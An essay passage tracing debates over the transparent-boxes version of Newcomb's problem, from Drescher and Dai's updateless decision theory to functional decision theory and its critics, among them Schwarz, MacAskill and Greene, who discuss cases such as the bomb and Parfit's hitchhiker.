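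Drescher doubted that anyone could draw this line. If a theorem-proving machine reports that a conjecture is true, its user seems to have learned some mathematics, but has also observed a machine. Similarly, a predictor might simulate the universe, work out that its laws and initial state lead to a million in the box, and tell the chooser so. The chooser could then rely on a mathematical fact without looking in the box. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked a bit ad hoc, but it helped with another problem. In that problem, a predictor tells you that you and another player will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, and the other player turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, you have no control over the paper if the predictor found the match by computing both choices.

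Holding the digit fixed may not be enough either, because choosers who see the million can still have a reason to do whatever they already expected to do. A chooser who is confident of one-boxing infers that the digit is not zero, so a policy of two-boxing would have left the box empty. One who is confident of two-boxing infers that the digit is zero, so a policy of one-boxing would have left it empty.

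UDT avoids this difficulty because it averages over the digit before taking account of the full box. Dai wrote a program for the case in which a zero is worth a billion dollars to the chooser. The billion adds $100 million to the average payoff of each policy, so one-boxing still has the higher average. S never infers from the visible million that the digit depends on its answer.

### Does the program presuppose the answer?

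Drescher called Dai's solution "very elegant", but suspected that the trick lay in setting up the program. Dai had used the same S for the prediction and for the choice. Drescher wrote a rival program in which the predictor consults S1, a constant copy of the agent, while the choice still comes from S. In the program for the ordinary transparent case, only one line changes:

```
    prediction = predict(S1, "full")
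```

S and S1 in fact give the same answer, so both programs fit everything that physically happens. They differ in what would happen if S gave another answer. In Dai's program, the prediction would change too. In the rival, S1's answer and the contents of the box would stay the same, so two-boxing would pay $1,000 more, as causal decision theorists believe about Newcomb's problem. Drescher thought Dai's program was the right one, but that somebody still had to explain why. Otherwise UDT might be assuming the answer it was supposed to provide.

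Dai replied that S is the agent's actual code, not a variable that can be placed anywhere. A real AI would begin with preferences about all possible world programs and discover which of them it was in by checking which ones run it with its memories and perceptions. In a puzzle, one assumes that the predictor has already supplied enough evidence about how the situation works.

Another reader argued that the program is part of the problem rather than the solution. If two programs give different results for some possible S, they describe different problems, and a puzzle that fits both is underspecified. On this view, the rival program describes a predictor that simulated somebody else. Drescher disagreed because the physical facts were fully specified and the programs differed only about an answer that S doesn't actually give. He thought the solution was underspecified, since the main job of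 a decision theory is to work out what would follow from such an answer.

Drescher seems right about this, although Dai could have defended UDT better in that exchange. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai had already said that choosing an output for S also affects any program logically equivalent to S. If S1 is a copy, an agent that recognises the equivalence will one-box under the rival program too. But Dai left this recognition to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and did not say how it would work. Yudkowsky hoped to replace the subroutine with one part that invents a causal graph and another that updates it, but conceded that the inventing was "still magic". UDT is precise once someone has decided what depends on the agent's answer, but one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that decision.

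### Drescher's other proposals

In his metacircular decision theory of 2009, Drescher tried to settle the same question by having the agent choose which facts to hold fixed according to the results of doing so. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky objected that the agent needs some theory to judge those results, and that different starting theories may lead to different conclusions. A follower of CDT who applies the procedure at 7 a.m. will decide to one-box if the predictor examines them after then, since their decision can affect what the predictor finds. If the predictor examined them earlier, they will still two-box, and the procedure gives them no reason to change.

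In April 2010, Drescher proposed the "agent simulates predictor" problem, which he distilled from prisoner's dilemmas that Dai and others had discussed. The agent has much more computing power than the predictor, so it can calculate the prediction before it chooses. Once it knows the prediction, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the prediction was. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out that the agent will reason like this, so it leaves the large box empty. An agent with too little computing power to calculate the prediction might one-box and get the million.

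Here the agent calculates what the chooser in the transparent-boxes problem can see. UDT was designed not to update on observations, but the versions then available still took account of facts the agent had proved. One participant suggested adopting Drescher's rule for the transparent boxes, so that the predictor would simulate an agent that sees a full box. Another argued that the predictor in this problem does not depend on the agent's decision. Drescher accepted that this was true in UDT's sense of "depend", but wrote that "the fact that UDT itself says so is insufficient reason to agree".

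According to a LessWrong participant who had talked with him, Drescher had also come to regard both his approach in *Good and Real* and his metacircular one as inadequate, and was starting over from a new perspective. He reportedly thought UDT was more promising but might not be the right approach either.

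## Functional decision theory and the philosophers' replies since 2017

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a successor to TDT and UDT and used the transparent-boxes problem as one of its main test cases. They credited the problem to Drescher's book and kept his rule that the predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing the million.

But their predictor differs from Drescher's, which runs a simulation stipulated to be accurate. Theirs is right 99% of the time and might use anything from a computer model to notes on scratch paper. One in a hundred one-boxers therefore finds the large box empty, and the same share of two-boxers find the million and leave with $1,001,000.

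### How FDT reaches one-boxing

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. As in TDT, they imagine their choice and the predictor's forecast changing together, because both depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link "subjunctive dependence".

With transparent boxes, the function can receive the input "full" or the input "empty", and the agent's model has a separate variable for the output in each case. After seeing the million, a follower of FDT keeps the original probabilities, much as in UDT, and uses the observation only to select the variable to adjust, here the output for "full". Let q be the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty box. The expected payoffs are:

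- One-boxing on "full": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two-boxing on "full": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing is far better whatever the value of q, and the best value of q is 1. FDT therefore recommends the conformist's policy of leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full and taking it when that box is empty.

The FDT agent rejects two-boxing for much the same reason as Drescher's chooser, which is that the large box would then probably be empty. But FDT explicitly applies this reasoning to a way of choosing, which is how Drescher's argument seemed to need to be read.

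Under FDT, not everything an agent can infer from an observation depends on the agent's choice. In another of the paper's cases, a homeowner has heard that their house may have termites, and an honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. The case closely resembles Drescher's case with the digit of pi. An owner who has the letter can infer from paying that the house is free of termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because the choice affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites.

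FDT gives this answer because the agent starts with a graph showing what depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing the graph, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Drescher had pressed Dai on much the same problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that one-boxing looks strange when the million is visible, but argue that many people already accept it in another form, Parfit's hitchhiker. If the driver charges $1,000 and the rescue is worth $1,000,000, they say, the two problems are precisely equivalent. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing a full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to the vivid desert or to the thought of betraying a rescuer.

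Yudkowsky and Soares add that followers of CDT and EDT would both commit themselves to one-boxing if they learned of the problem early enough. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, since EDT recommends one-boxing when the contents are hidden. Their main argument, though, is that followers of FDT almost always find the million, while followers of the other theories almost never do.

### Does greater wealth show greater rationality?

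In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published parts of his referee's report on the FDT paper, which a philosophy journal had rejected. He called FDT's advice about the transparent boxes "insane", but conceded that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. His main reply is that one-boxers are richer on average because the predictor offers them better options, so their greater wealth doesn't show that they choose better among the options they have. If two people each see the million, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more.

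Schwarz would test a decision theory by its results across a wide range of problems, no matter how the agents came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by this test, though he admits he can't prove the test is the right one. He also says CDT does better when the large box is empty. Under Drescher's rule, however, FDT also recommends taking the $1,000 in that case, so CDT does no better. Schwarz's predictor forecasts whether someone will one-box, but Schwarz doesn't say what she assumes that person will see.

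Schwarz accepts that an engineer might want to build agents who get better options, but he argues that the engineer could do this by changing what the agents want. For example, a vengeful agent who follows CDT would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and so would receive fewer threats. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters because the situation practically never arises.

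Schwarz also describes a case in which the agent's own existence corresponds to the visible million. Someone is sure that having children would make them miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist. They prefer a miserable life to not existing, so FDT recommends having children. A follower of CDT reasons that they already exist, doesn't have children, and has a better life. One reader replied that FDT makes its followers more likely to exist, but Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

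Greene, by contrast, would judge decision theories by their success, much as a scientist tests medicines. The decision theorist imagines giving different theories to otherwise similar agents and compares how they fare, so a full box counts in favour of the theory held by the agent who finds it.

Greene also rejects the common complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever reasoning leads to it. By contrast, if a demon killed all followers of CDT, their deaths would not be evidence about the merits of the theory. Greene compares the demon to somebody who poisons every patient given the real treatment in a flu trial.

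Greene's test starts when an agent can first adopt a theory. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, the test measures the process that produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality. Greene's argument therefore covers fewer cases than Drescher's.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as one decision problem. Yudkowsky and Soares claim success for FDT only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. With transparent boxes, an agent may find a box empty because of what they would have done had it been full, so the problem is fair only if both situations belong to the same dilemma. Schwarz treats them as different problems, so that the predictor sets people's options in one according to how they would behave in the other. Neither view is obviously right, and each supports the conclusion of the side that holds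 it.

### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill introduced a much harsher thought experiment. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated your choice and put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and otherwise left it empty. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

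FDT recommends Left. A policy of taking Left saves $100 in almost every case and leads to death in one case out of 10²⁴. The policy is worth adopting unless you would pay more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴) to avoid such a death.

MacAskill thinks this breaks a principle any decision theory should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain of the state of the world and of what each option will bring, you should take the option with the best outcome. The principle also rules out leaving the $1,000 when you can see the million in the other box.

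Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted FDT's recommendation in a milder version of the bomb case. In their example, a blackmailer will cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000, but she makes the threat only if she predicts payment. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to a victim who has already received the threat and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing.

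In the single-simulation version, someone who sees the million and leaves the $1,000 does what the predictor expected, but someone who sees the bomb and takes Left proves the predictor wrong. The EA Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* also draws this contrast. This difference makes the bomb case more like Drescher's dual-simulation version, in which the chooser gives something up for a benefit that is visibly missing. The post also revises the bomb case so that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. MacAskill hadn't specified what the simulated chooser sees, whereas Drescher's rule specifies this for the transparent boxes.

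The LessWrong post *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that one should take Left, since people who would do so almost never meet the bomb. It quotes a comparison with boarding a plane that later crashes, a decision we should judge by what the passengers knew at the time. But the passengers board without knowing the plane will crash, whereas MacAskill's chooser has already seen the bomb.

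A commenter on that post questioned whether the chooser can assume the scene is real, since a predictor can work out how you would respond to something you never see. On this view, the full box is real if you one-box and only hypothetical if you two-box. Another commenter replied that whatever is happening to someone is real by definition. The first commenter's argument resembles the idea that you might be the simulation, which Drescher preferred not to rely on.

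A stronger reply is that following Guaranteed Payoffs can itself leave you worse off. One reader of MacAskill's critique imagined a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1, but the predictor will pay only if it predicts that you would pay after losing. If you follow the principle, you keep your dollar after losing, so the predictor won't pay you when you win, and you miss out on a bet worth 50 cents on average. This won't persuade a causal theorist who already accepts losing the million in Newcomb's problem, but it makes the principle seem less harmless.

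### Which predictors count?

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that FDT is too vague to recommend anything and that its supposed recommendations are extremely implausible. MacAskill also criticizes FDT as vague. In his example, a predictor might do better than chance simply by knowing that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She would have no model of your decision procedure, so FDT would seem to recommend two-boxing.

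The 2021 defence accepts this result. Another LessWrong post, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, likewise argues for one-boxing by assuming that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. For that argument to apply, someone who sees the million must also know how the predictor made her forecast. Drescher's detailed snapshot and simulation meet this condition about as clearly as any method could.

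MacAskill doubts, however, that there is any objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "positive" in that country, the two calculators differ only in notation, but if it means "negative", they run different algorithms. The 2021 defence replies that both contain the same calculation however people read the display. That seems right for this example, but it doesn't provide a general test for whether two processes run the same algorithm.

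Schwarz also objects that the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. If a function in fact returns "one-box", the agent must still consider what would follow if it returned "two-box". In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, including that the large box is full, that it is empty, or that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the obstacle is technical, since mathematicians already reason about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictory. But they have no satisfactory account of how the agent should reason from such a supposition.

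### Good dispositions and irrational acts

One can agree that it is good to be a one-boxer and still deny that one-boxing is rational. MacAskill compares the distinction to chess, where checkmate determines who wins but players choose their moves by rules of thumb. FDT might similarly describe a good decision procedure without being right about which acts are rational.

The philosopher Justin Fisher tried to close this gap with a disposition-based decision theory, in which the value of a disposition determines which act is rational. He assesses dispositions at a "critical point", the last natural opportunity for them to form before the choice. Schwarz thought FDT was so similar to Fisher's theory that he criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for not mentioning Fisher.

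When a LessWrong reader recommended Fisher's theory in 2009, Drescher objected that the critical point comes too late if the predictor took her snapshot before the agent was born. He also doubted that cultivating a disposition gives anyone a reason to act on it. Unless the disposition removes the ability to choose differently, he wrote, "you still need a reason" when the time comes. The reader answered that someone who breaks promises under pressure was never disposed to keep them. This may be true of the word "disposition", but it gives a person looking at a million dollars no reason to leave the $1,000.

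Schwarz thinks there is no such reason. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), he accepts that an agent who knows about the prediction in advance should bind themselves to one-boxing if they can. Their future self would then carry out the plan without deciding anything, so a rational agent might end up one-boxing but could not rationally decide to.

Schwarz also doesn't think that everyone should bind themselves just in case. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but committed two-boxers get $1,001,000 and committed one-boxers get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, since the demon punishes people for their behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no relevant difference from the original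 problem. A reader objected that people often benefit from being trustworthy in real life, whereas such demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people already care about integrity and about one another, so their cooperation may not require a new decision theory.

The EA Forum post presents FDT as a theory of commitment. It proposes that readers make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. This resembles a theory that Christopher Meacham discussed in 2010, on which agents act as they would have bound themselves to act, given their initial beliefs. According to the post, the great commitment leads to the same choices as FDT but doesn't require calling those choices rational or saying that anyone controls the past. In the post's version of the bomb case, the chooser weeps and reaches for the safe box but finally, out of loyalty to their past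 self, takes the one with the bomb.

A commitment made today can't affect a snapshot already taken. The post's answer is that hardly anyone has faced predictors accurate enough for this to matter. The author also regards the commitment account as less correct than the usual LessWrong view, and offers it mainly to make FDT's advice easier to accept. The account supplies the reason that Drescher found missing from Fisher's theory, but only by making loyalty one of the things the chooser cares about, whereas Drescher's own chooser leaves the $1,000 for the sake of the million.
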